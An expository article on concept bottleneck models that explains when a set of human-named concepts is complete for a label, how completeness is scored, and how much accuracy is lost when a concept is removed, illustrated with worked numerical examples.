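# Concept completeness and the accuracy lost when annotated concepts are removed

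## What is a concept bottleneck model, and when is its concept set complete?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present in a raw input, such as a photograph, and then predicts a label from those estimates alone. The concepts are attributes named by humans, such as "black wing" for a bird or "bone spur" for a knee X-ray. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present name and a general recipe. Systems for recognising faces and identifying animals had already used the idea in 2009, but ordinary neural networks, which predict the label directly from pixels, soon overtook them in accuracy.

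Concept bottleneck models are attractive because people can read and correct the concepts, but they may be less accurate. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that this loss of accuracy still deters practitioners where accuracy is critical. Part of any loss from restricting a model to concepts people understand depends on whether the list of concepts includes everything that determines the label.

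### One photograph, step by step

Most research on these models uses CUB, the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Annotators labeled the photographs for 312 attributes, and most studies follow Koh and colleagues in keeping 112 of them.

A concept bottleneck model classifies a photograph of a crow in two steps. First, the concept encoder g turns the pixels, x, into concept scores. In the 2020 experiments, g was a pretrained image network with its last layer resized to 112 outputs, one for each concept. The score for "black wing" might correspond to a probability of 0.97 and the score for "red wing" to 0.01. Then the label predictor f, here a single linear layer, computes a weighted sum of the 112 scores for each of the 200 species and predicts the species with the highest sum. In symbols, the predicted label is f(g(x)).

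The word "bottleneck" refers to the restriction that f receives only the predicted concepts, not x itself. As Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, the predicted class depends on x only through the predicted concepts. If a crow and a raven produced the same 112 scores, the model would have to give them the same label, even if their photographs differed in other ways.

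A concept score of 0.97 is soft. Rounding it to 1 makes it a hard score, which records only "present" or "absent". Some models pass on the logit, the unbounded number from which the probability is computed, and this also counts as soft. A soft score has room for more information than the concept itself. Leakage is label-relevant information that a concept's representation carries but the true concept label does not contain. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found leakage even when the encoder was trained without the label. Rounding leaves less room for this extra information, so *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models with hard scores as its non-leaky baselines.

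### Training, and the model to compare with

Each training example consists of an input x, its true concept values c and its label y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training on these examples.

In independent training the two halves never meet. The encoder learns to predict c from x, and the label predictor learns to predict y from the true c, although at test time it has to work with the encoder's imperfect scores. Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to the scores that the encoder actually produces, so that f can adapt to the encoder's habitual mistakes. Joint training fits both halves at once by minimising

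label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ sets how much a concept error counts against a label error. A large λ pushes the result towards sequential training. As λ shrinks to zero the concepts drop out of the objective altogether, and what remains is an ordinary network with a layer that happens to have 112 units.

That ordinary network is the black-box baseline: a model of comparable size, trained on the same task with no concept constraint. The accuracy gap is its accuracy minus the bottleneck model's. The test errors that Koh and colleagues reported on CUB convert to these figures:

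| Model | What the label predictor learns from | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | 76.0% | 6.5 points |
| Sequential | Scores from a finished encoder | 75.7% | 6.8 points |
| Joint | Scores from an encoder still in training | 80.1% | 2.4 points |
| Black-box baseline | No concept loss at all | 82.5% | – |

Joint training closes most of the gap because the label loss can change the concept scores. The 2.4 points should therefore be interpreted with caution, since a score that has shifted to help predict species may no longer measure exactly the concept it is named after.

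The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. The same team trained a network to predict species directly, using the concepts only as an additional training signal, and it reached 83.8%, 3.7 points above the joint model. Tapli and colleagues use a different baseline, a linear classifier on the same image features that feed the bottleneck. Gaps from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

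### Correcting a concept by hand

Unlike a black-box network, a concept bottleneck model allows interventions, in which a person replaces a predicted concept with its correct value at test time and the label predictor recomputes the label. For example, a birdwatcher who cannot name the species may still see that the wing is black and correct that concept if the model got it wrong.

Koh and colleagues simulated this with an oracle that supplies true concept values. On a second task, grading the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB, the sequential and joint models use logits, which have no natural "true" value, so the team set each logit to the 95th percentile of its training range if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They also corrected related concepts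 together, since a person who reports a wing's colour answers both "red wing" and "black wing" at once.

How much interventions help depends on how the model was trained. In the X-ray task, the independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections but better once all ten concepts were correct, as one would expect, since its label predictor had learned from true concept values. A joint model that weighted the label too heavily got slightly worse when it was given the true concept values.

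### The definition of completeness

Interventions can repair a wrong value on the list, but they cannot add a line to it. Whether the list is long enough is the question of completeness, and the usual definition comes from information theory. A concept set C is complete for a label Y and an input X when

I(Y; X | C) = 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information between label and input, given the concepts. It equals H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C), where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label, in bits. When it is zero, someone who knows the true value of every concept learns nothing more about the label from the picture. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition as "approximately zero" and observes that concept bottleneck models rely on it implicitly.

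The same paper gives the example of a model that needs the concept "scales" to classify an animal as a reptile. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a collection holds 100 photographs, of 40 lizards, 20 salamanders and 40 mice, and that each is labelled "reptile" or "not a reptile". The concepts are "four legs", "fur" and "scales". All three kinds of animal have four legs, but only the lizards have scales and only the mice have fur. Each kind therefore has a different combination of concepts, so a rule that uses only the concepts can label all 100 photographs correctly.

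Without "scales" on the list, lizards and salamanders share the pattern "four legs, no fur", so any rule must give all 60 of them the same answer. The better answer is "reptile", which is right for the 40 lizards and wrong for the 20 salamanders. Adding the 40 mice, which are still classified correctly, brings the total to 80 out of 100. This is the concept-only ceiling, the highest accuracy any rule can reach from the true concept labels alone. It stays at 80% even with a better encoder, a more elaborate label predictor, or a person who corrects every concept. The photographs still show the scales, so a black-box network could in principle get all 100 right, which would make the accuracy gap 20 points. Removing "scales" also raises I(Y; X | C) from 0 to about 0.55 bits.

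The definition is easy to over-read in a few ways.

- Completeness does not promise perfect accuracy. If a careless clerk had flipped one label in ten at random, the three concepts would still be complete, because the photograph says nothing about the clerk's slips. No model could expect to beat 90%, and the black-box network would be stuck there as well.
- It belongs to a set and a task together. The same three concepts would be useless for telling one species of lizard from another.
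- A complete set can contain dead weight. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the pair "black" and "dark colour", where the former entails the latter. Dropping a concept that the others already imply leaves the set complete.
- It concerns the true concept values and not the encoder's estimates of them.

An older notion of completeness uses a different reference point, the predictions of a given model. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) asked how sufficient a set of concepts is for explaining those predictions. The completeness scores now in use developed from that question.

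A complete set does not even imply that the bottleneck costs anything. In the X-ray task, whose ten concepts include the signs that radiologists use to assign the grade, the sequential and joint models had a lower error than the black-box baseline (0.418 against 0.441). Koh and colleagues sketched a reason, for a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the label depends on the input only through the concepts, which makes the set complete by assumption. With k concepts, d input dimensions, and noise variances σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the label, they compared the excess error of the two models, meaning the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable. As the training set grows,

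excess error of independent bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and equal noise in both places, the bound is about one half. The bottleneck does better here because the concepts identify the few input directions that matter, while the standard model has to find them from noisy labels. This result assumes a linear model with the right concepts, so it doesn't show that the bottleneck would still do better if some concepts were missing.

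Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete concept sets the usual case, since annotation is expensive and nobody can be sure in advance which concepts a future task will need. Marcou and colleagues call incompleteness a central challenge for the field. Even for CUB, whether the concept set is complete depends on which annotations one uses, because Koh and colleagues used majority voting to give every photograph of a species the same concept values.

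### Three things called a missing concept

Papers use the phrase "missing concept" for at least three different problems, and only one of them makes a concept set incomplete.

The subject here is concepts that are absent from the vocabulary, like "scales" above. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example, using drawings of fictional robots that a model sorts into two types by their body parts. The type depends partly on whether the feet are pointy or flat, and feet come in ten subtypes. One version of the concept list replaced the general foot concept with the six subtypes that occur in the training data, as annotators working from that sample might have done. In the test data, 40% of the robots had one of the other four subtypes. For these robots, every foot concept on the list was false, so nothing on the list showed whether their feet were pointy.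 Even with every listed concept corrected, the model classified only 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. With the general foot concept on the list, the figures were 91% and 93%.

A concept may instead be on the list but annotated for only some examples. Of the ten datasets most common in this research, Skirzyński and colleagues mark five as having unrecorded concept values, such as "not visible" in CUB or "not mentioned" in a collection of chest X-rays. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a pipeline with roughly 1,000 annotated images per concept, which trains the encoder only on the annotations that exist. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses semi-supervised learning, which draws on unlabelled data as well as labelled data. Missing annotations can make the encoder worse, but they do not change I(Y; X | C),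 because the concept has a true value on every image whether or not it was annotated.

The encoder may also fail to detect a concept that is listed and annotated. In the robot example, it detected knees no better than chance. Even with the right vocabulary, the bottleneck model reached only 84.5% accuracy, compared with 88% for the black-box network. Correcting the predicted concepts raised it to 92%. With the faulty foot vocabulary, correcting all the predicted concepts raised the model from 77.6% to 85.7%, still about two points below the black-box network.

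An accuracy gap alone is therefore not evidence that the concept set is incomplete. Correcting every predicted concept helps to separate the causes, because it removes errors due to poor concept detection but not those due to missing concepts. The test is harder to interpret when the label predictor relies on information leaked through the concept scores, because correcting a score can also erase that information.

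### A direct route from input to label

In 2020, Koh and colleagues listed incomplete concept sets as a direction for future work and proposed adding a direct connection from x to y alongside the bottleneck. Such a connection is now called a side channel. It consists of extra unsupervised units that give the label predictor information about the input without passing it through the concepts. In the reptile example, a side channel could carry information about scales even if no one had named scales as a concept.

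They also noted that the side channel prevents a person from cleanly correcting a single concept, because it may carry information about that concept too. If a radiologist tells the model that there is no bone spur, the side channel may still pass on evidence for one. They suggested restraining the side channel, either with a penalty or with a training objective that discourages it from carrying information about the existing concepts.

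Researchers still disagree about whether the trade is worthwhile. Tapli and colleagues object that part of the prediction then no longer rests on concepts a human can understand, and they try to narrow the gap without such units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies, in effect, that a strict bottleneck on an incomplete concept set cannot be accurate, so the label predictor must get some of the missing information another way, but it must still respond properly when a person corrects a concept.

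## How is the completeness of a concept set scored?

A concept set is complete when I(Y; X | C) = 0, but nobody can calculate this exactly for photographs, because that requires the probability of each label given every possible image. Researchers instead test how accurately they can predict the label from the concepts. Yeh and colleagues proposed the score that later papers have used or adapted. They designed it to explain a network already trained without concepts, so it rates directions inside that network rather than a list of annotations. This causes several problems when researchers apply the score to concept bottleneck models.

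### The score, step by step

A trained image classifier f can be split at one of its later layers. The part before the split, Φ, turns an image x into activations, which are the numbers this layer outputs. The part after the split, h, turns the activations into a probability for each class, so f(x) = h(Φ(x)).

In a convolutional network the activations form a grid, and each cell depends on one part of the image. Yeh and colleagues give the example of VGG-16, a standard image network whose fifth convolutional layer outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 512 activations per cell. The number of parts, T, is then 49, and the number of activations per part, d, is 512. Each part covers 164 × 164 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so neighbouring parts overlap.

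The calculation has five steps.

1. Represent each of the m concepts by a vector of length 1 in the space of activations. The vector can come from images that people have labelled with the concept, or from an algorithm that looks for useful directions by itself.
2. For each part of the image, take the inner product of its activations with each concept vector. A large value means that the part resembles the concept. Set any value below a threshold β to zero, because a low value shows only that the part is not close to the concept.
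3. Rescale the m values for each part so that together they form a vector of length 1. The values for all the parts make up the image's concept scores, v(x), which are T × m numbers in total.
4. Train a map g that turns the concept scores back into activations. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer perceptron, a small neural network, with 500 hidden units.
5. Pass the reconstructed activations through h, whose weights stay frozen, and count how often the predicted class matches the true label on validation images.

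To illustrate steps 2 and 3 with invented numbers, suppose there are three concepts, β is 0.2, and one part of an image has inner products of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The threshold changes the 0.1 to 0. The resulting vector, (0.6, 0, 0.3), has length 0.67, and dividing by that length gives (0.89, 0, 0.45).

The completeness score compares the accuracy from step 5 with the accuracy of the original network:

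completeness = (A_concepts − a_r) / (A_network − a_r).

Here A_concepts is the accuracy of h(g(v(x))) with the best possible g, A_network is the accuracy of f(x), and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they support the same accuracy as the whole network. Suppose a network sorts images into 50 classes with 90% accuracy, and its accuracy drops to 80% when all the information has to pass through the concept scores. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time, so the score is (0.80 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.89.

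Yeh and colleagues kept h, although training a new classifier directly on the concept scores would be simpler. They did this so that the completeness score would depend on the architecture and parameters of the network they wanted to explain, and so that only g would need training.

The formula counts matches with the true labels, although the score is meant to measure how well the concepts explain the network's predictions. Suppose a network and its concept-based reconstruction are each 80% accurate but make mistakes on different images. The score is 1, even though the two disagree on 40% of the images. The score can even exceed 1, because g is trained on the true labels and may correct some of the network's mistakes.

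### Scoring a dataset instead of a network

For a concept bottleneck model, it is often more useful to know whether the concepts determine the labels than whether they explain some other network. Yeh and colleagues mention a variant for this purpose, and Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, state it more clearly. They replace Φ and h with identity functions, which leave their input unchanged, and the network's prediction with the label itself. The label always matches itself, so the denominator becomes 1 − a_r:

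completeness for a dataset = (A_concepts − a_r) / (1 − a_r).

If g receives the true annotations, A_concepts is the concept-only ceiling. In the earlier example of 40 lizards, 20 salamanders and 40 mice, the ceiling for "reptile" was 80% without the concept "scales". With chance at 50%, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Adding "scales" raises the score to 1.

In this variant, noise in the labels lowers the score just as a missing concept would. When the careless clerk from the previous section flips one label in ten, the complete set of three concepts scores only 0.8. Putting the accuracy of a black-box baseline in the denominator would bring the score back to 1, because the clerk's errors limit the baseline equally, but the score would then depend on how well the baseline was trained.

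### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also used completeness as a training objective for discovering concepts. Their algorithm adjusts the concept vectors and g together to make the reconstructed predictions as accurate as possible. An extra term in the objective draws each concept vector closer to the image parts that most resemble it and pushes different concept vectors apart. The resulting concepts have no names, so people interpret them by looking at the image parts closest to each vector.

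The first test used artificial images for which the researchers knew the correct concepts. Each of 15 kinds of shape appeared in an image with probability one half, in a random colour and position. Every image had 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was whether shape 3 was present, and another was whether exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. A good method should therefore find five concepts, one for each relevant shape.

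Twenty graduate students looked at the ten nearest image parts for each discovered concept and chose the shape the parts shared. Eight students assessed each method. With the completeness-based method, all eight students identified all five relevant shapes. The average was 3.9 for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and 3.0 for ACE, an earlier method that clusters pieces of images. The completeness-based method also had the highest completeness score, but this is weaker evidence because it was the only method that optimised that score.

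The second test used Animals with Attributes, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and a network with 90% accuracy. The algorithm started with 70 concepts. Whenever two concept vectors had an inner product above 0.95, the researchers dropped one as a duplicate, which left 53. Completeness stayed above 0.9 as they varied the weights on the interpretability terms from 2 to 20. One concept corresponded to the texture of grass and was important for recognising squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A person listing these animals' attributes might well leave out grass, although a network can use it to classify them correctly.

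The third test used film reviews from IMDB, which a network classified as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Each "part" was a run of ten words. A set of four concepts, two with mostly negative phrases and two with mostly positive ones, had a completeness of 0.97. With chance at 50%, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. However, the predictor received far more than four numbers for each review, because each concept has a separate value for every part.

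The researchers also tested whether phrases typical of each concept affected the network's predictions. For each concept, they appended five such phrases to every test review and recorded the average predicted probability that the review was positive. This average was 0.516 without the phrases. It fell to 0.103 for a concept linked to blunt criticism such as "awful" and "worst" and to 0.364 for the other negative concept, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 for the two positive ones.

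### Dividing the score among the concepts

To measure how much each concept contributes to the total, Yeh and colleagues introduced ConceptSHAP. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time in a random order and noting how much the completeness score rises when concept i joins. The ConceptSHAP value of concept i is the average rise over all possible orders. If η(S) is the completeness of a set S, the formula is

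s_i = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S.

Four conditions single out this way of dividing the score:

- The values add up to the completeness of the whole set.
- Two concepts that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- A concept that never changes the score gets zero.
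- The values for a weighted sum of two completeness scores are the same weighted sum of the separate values.

An exact calculation requires the completeness of every subset. The 53 animal concepts have about 9 × 10¹⁵ subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimated the values by regression. For the four film-review concepts, they reported values of 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These add up to 0.901 rather than 0.97, perhaps because they are estimates. The milder of the two negative concepts had the highest value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it may help more with weakly negative sentences, which the blunter concept misses.

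ConceptSHAP does not measure how much accuracy a model would lose if one concept were removed. Two invented tasks, each with two concepts, A and B, illustrate this. In the XOR task, A and B are independent, each is present half the time, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. In the duplicate task, A and B are always both present or both absent, and the label is "yes" when they are present.

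| | XOR task | Duplicate task |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness with no concepts | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness with A only | 0 | 1 |
| Completeness with B only | 0 | 1 |
| Completeness with A and B | 1 | 1 |
| ConceptSHAP value of each concept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Completeness lost by removing one concept | 1 | 0 |

In the XOR task, the first concept added contributes nothing to the score and the second contributes 1. In the duplicate task, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. Each concept is added first in half of the orders, so its average contribution is 0.5 in both tasks. But removing one concept from the full set lowers the score from 1 to 0 in the XOR task and doesn't change it in the duplicate task.

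The loss from removing a single concept is the score of the full set minus the score without that concept. Calculating this loss for all m concepts takes m + 1 scores instead of 2^m. However, in the duplicate task the loss is zero for both A and B, although removing both would eliminate the entire score.

### A closed form for one binary concept

In the simplest case there is no need to train g at all. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, derived an exact formula for one binary concept and a model with two possible answers. They write c(x) = 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and h(x) = 1 or −1 for the model's answer. The best accuracy that any rule can reach from the concept is

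A_concepts = ½ + ½ × Σ |E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| × Pr(c(x) = ℓ),

where the sum runs over ℓ = 1 and ℓ = −1, and E means the average.

A rule based only on whether the concept is present must give one answer for all images with the concept and one for all images without it. Its accuracy is highest when it gives the majority answer in each group. If the average of h(x) in a group is e, the majority answer is right for a share (1 + |e|)/2 of that group. Averaging these shares, weighted by group size, gives the formula.

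We can check the formula on the reptile example, using a model that classifies all 100 photographs correctly and the single concept "fur". The 40 mice have fur and are not reptiles, so the average of h(x) for them is −1. Of the 60 animals without fur, 40 are reptiles and 20 are not, so their average is (40 − 20)/60 = 1/3. The formula gives ½ + ½ × (1 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.6) = 0.8. This matches the 80% counted earlier for "fur" and "four legs" together, since all the animals have four legs.

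Feng and colleagues count matches with the model's answers instead of the true labels. They explain the choice with the example of a lending model, where whether a borrower repaid is irrelevant to whether the borrower's profession influenced the model's decision. The model always matches its own answers, so the denominator of the completeness score becomes 1 − a_r, as in the dataset variant. With chance at 50%, "fur" scores 0.6.

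The same counting works for several binary concepts, with one group for each combination of values. But 112 concepts have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, so many photographs may be alone in their group. A photograph that is alone always agrees with the majority of its group, so a naive count would approach 100% even for meaningless concepts. Larger concept sets therefore need a rule that can generalise to unseen combinations, which g provides.

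### How the score depends on g

The definition refers to the best possible g, but an experiment only has the g that researchers trained. If g is too simple or was not trained for long enough, the score is too low and a complete set looks incomplete. If researchers measure accuracy on the images they used to train g, the score can be too high.

XOR shows how much the choice of g can matter. In the dataset variant, a g with a hidden layer can get every case right, so the score is 1. The best rule based on a weighted sum of A and B answers "yes" unless both are absent. It is right for three of the four equally common combinations, so the score is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Standard training would not find this rule, because the usual classification loss for such a linear model is lowest when both weights are zero, which leaves the model guessing.

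The label predictor in a concept bottleneck model is often a single linear layer. A concept set can score 1 when completeness is measured with a 500-unit perceptron and still leave a linear bottleneck model well behind the black-box baseline. In that case the remedy is a more flexible label predictor, and adding concepts may be unnecessary.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, separate the information in the concepts from the quality of any particular g. They drop the frozen part of the network and define the model completeness error as

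MCE = the smallest possible RMSE between f(x) and q(C(x)), over all functions q,

where C(x) is the concept representation of the image and RMSE is the root mean square error. An MCE of zero means that the concepts are enough to recover the network's outputs exactly. Unlike Yeh's score, it measures how closely one can reproduce those outputs, including the network's mistakes.

Nobody can try all functions q, but it is possible to bound the error. Suppose that a decoder reconstructs the activations from the concepts with an error of RE, and that the rest of the network is L-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the activations by some amount changes the output by at most L times that amount. Feeding the reconstructed activations into the rest of the network is one possible q, and its error, FE, is at most L times RE. The best q can only do as well or better, so

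MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE.

Kůr and colleagues tested these bounds on ResNet-50, an image network, using five methods of discovering concepts and sets of 5, 25 and 50 concepts. Before the final layer, FE was only about a quarter of its bound, so a large reconstruction error does not prove that the concepts are incomplete. They also trained new predictors on the concepts to look for a better q, but these reduced the error of the decoder-based prediction by at most about 9%, which suggests that the choice of predictor made little difference there. Algorithms extracted these concepts from the network's activations, so annotated concepts might behave differently.

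### Activations are not annotations

An annotation such as "black wing" is a single bit, present or absent, whereas the score of Yeh and colleagues uses T continuous values per concept. In the VGG-16 example, ten concepts would give 490 numbers, which encode how strongly each concept appears and where in the image. Some of this extra information may help predict the label, which would make it leakage in the sense of the previous section. A score near 1 for the activations therefore does not imply a high concept-only ceiling.

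The distinction remains even when the concepts have human-chosen names. *CEBaB* (2022) applied the score to language models that rate restaurant reviews, with ambiance, food, service and noise as the concepts. Completeness was above 0.9 for every model. But g, which again had 500 hidden units, received the models' activations along four learned directions rather than the annotators' labels, and the score could be lower with only the four labels for each review.

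Annotations can also miss distinctions that a network's activations contain. Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning without Continual Training*, note that several handwritten letters in their data have identical concept annotations, so a concept bottleneck model cannot tell those letters apart. Their model predicts the label from an internal representation instead. The annotations help shape this representation during training but do not restrict it, so it can hold information that separates the letters. A high completeness score for such a representation would not show that the annotations are complete.

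*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini and Chakraborti, 2025) measures the extra information directly, using mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Its concepts-task leakage score measures how much more a learned concept reveals about the label than the annotated concept does. Its interconcept score measures how much more the learned concepts reveal about one another than the annotated concepts do. Both can help show when a high completeness score for soft concept scores comes partly from leakage, though neither measures completeness itself. They apply to hard scores, probabilities, logits and vectors.

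### High scores for meaningless concepts

Yeh and colleagues recognised that a concept set could be complete and still make no sense to people, and took this as a possible sign that the network relies on something hard to explain. They also proved that, under very strict assumptions, the directions found by PCA maximise a squared-error version of the score. PCA does not encourage those directions to match human concepts, so their own algorithm needs extra terms for interpretability.

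Tapli and colleagues built concept bottleneck models for ImageNet100, a set of images from 100 classes, using random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as the concepts. The models' accuracy was still above 85%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same image features. Chance accuracy is 1%, so the formula of Yeh and colleagues would give these vocabularies a completeness of at least 0.93.

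In these models, the concept scores are W_c z, where z is the vector of image features and W_c is a matrix. The label predictor multiplies these scores by another matrix, W_f, so the whole computation is W_f W_c z, and W_f W_c is itself a single matrix. If there are at least as many concepts as image features, and the concept directions span the feature space, W_c loses no information about z. W_f can then undo W_c, so the names of the concepts make no difference to the prediction.

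When Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step to the concept encoder, accuracy with random strings was roughly 25 points lower than with relevant concepts, but still far above chance. A high completeness score therefore means little unless researchers also calculate the score for an irrelevant list of the same length.

Side channels create a related problem. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, discuss a completeness score that compares predictions made with side-channel values inferred from the concepts to predictions made with values computed from the image. In one of their examples, the concepts contain all the relevant information, but the model also uses a side channel consisting of a single unnamed neuron. Completeness is 1 because the neuron's value follows from information in the concepts, yet a person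 cannot tell what the neuron represents. Debot and Marra propose instead to measure how much the model uses its side channel, with a Sidechannel Independence Score.

### Other scores from 2025 and 2026

The measures described so far all require a trained model. Tapli and colleagues also proposed Goodness of Concepts, which needs no bottleneck model and can help people choose a vocabulary before training. It uses a vision-language model to rate how well each concept name matches an image, standardises the ratings, turns the 100 highest into probabilities that add up to 1, and computes their entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts match the image much better than the others. The maximum entropy for 100 concepts is ln 100, or about 4.605.

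These are the average entropies per image:

| Concept list | ImageNet100 | Places365 (scenes) | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.660 | 3.077 | 4.305 |
| Roman-law terms | 4.504 | 4.505 | 4.491 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.566 | 4.553 |

The relevant concepts do best on all three datasets, but on CUB the annotated attributes score only 0.19 below the Roman-law terms. This small difference may depend partly on how well the vision-language model matches fine details of a bird to text, since Tapli and colleagues found that the ratings vary between such models and that no single threshold works for all.

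Goodness of Concepts measures relevance and cannot establish completeness. A second version averages the ratings over all images of a class before computing entropy, but it still scores each class separately. If lizards and salamanders both matched "four legs" strongly and nothing else on the list, both classes would have low entropy even though the list could not distinguish them.

*ReCBM* (2026) looks for small sets of concepts that are sufficient for a task. It scores a set by dividing the accuracy with the selected concepts by the accuracy with the full list. It adds concepts one at a time, starting from none, until this ratio and a similar ratio for predicting the concepts themselves reach a target. The ratio doesn't subtract chance, so in a two-class task with a full-list accuracy of 90%, guessing would score 0.56. The ratio also can't reveal concepts missing from the full list. In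 the reptile example without "scales", "fur" alone and the full list both give 80% accuracy, so the ratio is 1 despite the missing concept.

An information-theoretic score can differ from one based on accuracy. In the same example, the uncertainty about whether an animal is a reptile is 0.97 bits, and 0.55 bits remain once the concepts other than "scales" are known. Those concepts therefore supply 43% of the information, whereas the accuracy-based completeness score is 0.6. For real images, these quantities are hard to estimate from a limited number of examples.

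*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) defines completeness through a game. A prover selects a few concepts from an image, and a verifier must recognise the class from that selection alone. An adversary also selects concepts, but tries to mislead the verifier into naming a wrong class. Here "completeness" means that the verifier rarely fails to recognise the class from the prover's selection, and "soundness" means that the adversary rarely succeeds. Together, the two error rates give a lower bound on the mutual information between the class and the selected concepts. The bound applies to small selections for individual images, so it does not show whether the full vocabulary is complete. Checking the underlying probabilities on data also requires the same selections to recur across images, which becomes less likely as the vocabulary grows.

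## What should happen in theory when one concept is removed?

A completeness score depends partly on how well researchers trained the predictor g, so a lower score after a concept is removed doesn't prove that the concept mattered. Small artificial tasks avoid this problem because researchers can use simple arithmetic to find the accuracy of the best possible rule for every subset of the concepts. In these tasks, removing one concept can halve the accuracy or leave it unchanged, even when the label depends on every concept in the same way.

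### A formula for the concept-only ceiling

For each combination c of true concept values, the best rule answers with the most probable label, and it is right with probability max_y P(y | c). The concept-only ceiling is the average of this probability over all combinations:

ceiling = E[max_y P(y | C)] = Σ P(c) × max_y P(y | c).

In the reptile example without "scales", lizards and salamanders share one combination and mice have another, so the formula gives 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, as before. For one binary concept and two possible answers, this sum equals the closed form that Feng and colleagues derived.

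Removing a concept merges combinations that differed only in that concept, and the rule must then give the whole merged group one answer. If the same answer was best in both parts, the accuracy ceiling stays the same; otherwise it falls. It can never rise, because any rule that works without the concept can also be used when the concept is available.

A concept can therefore carry information without raising the highest achievable accuracy. Suppose that 90% of patients with a fever and a cough have a disease, as do 70% of patients with a fever but no cough. The best prediction for every patient with a fever is "ill", so removing "cough" doesn't lower accuracy. But if the input shows the cough, the concept list without "cough" is incomplete, because the input still changes the probability of disease given the remaining concepts.

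### What entropy implies about accuracy

Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, note that one can rarely calculate the smallest possible error directly, and that the best bounds on it come from information theory. These bounds depend on H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known. When the image determines the label exactly, H(Y | C) equals I(Y; X | C), which is zero for a complete set of concepts. In that case, the bounds give a range of accuracies for a given degree of incompleteness.

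Let e be the smallest possible error, 1 minus the ceiling, and let M be the number of labels. Fano's inequality, in the form that *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) gives, is

H(Y | C) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. To see why it holds, imagine someone who has made the best guess and now wants to know the true label. They first ask whether the guess was right, and the answer supplies at most h(e) bits on average. If the guess was wrong, which happens a share e of the time, they ask which of the other M − 1 labels is correct, and this supplies at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The two answers settle the matter, so the uncertainty at the start can't have been larger than their sum. A large H(Y | C) therefore forces a large error.

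A second bound limits the error from above:

e ≤ ½ × H(Y | C), with H in bits.

Each remaining bit of uncertainty can thus lower accuracy by at most 50 points. Sason and Verdú credit this bound to Baladová, to Chu and Chueh, and to Hellman and Raviv. It is easy to check with two labels. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and an error of ½, so it meets the bound exactly. If one label is more likely than the other but not certain, the entropy is more than twice the error. For example, a guess that is wrong a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.81 bits.

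With the concept "scales" removed, H(Y | C) for the reptiles is 0.55 bits. The bounds put the error between about 0.13 and 0.28, and the actual error is 0.20.

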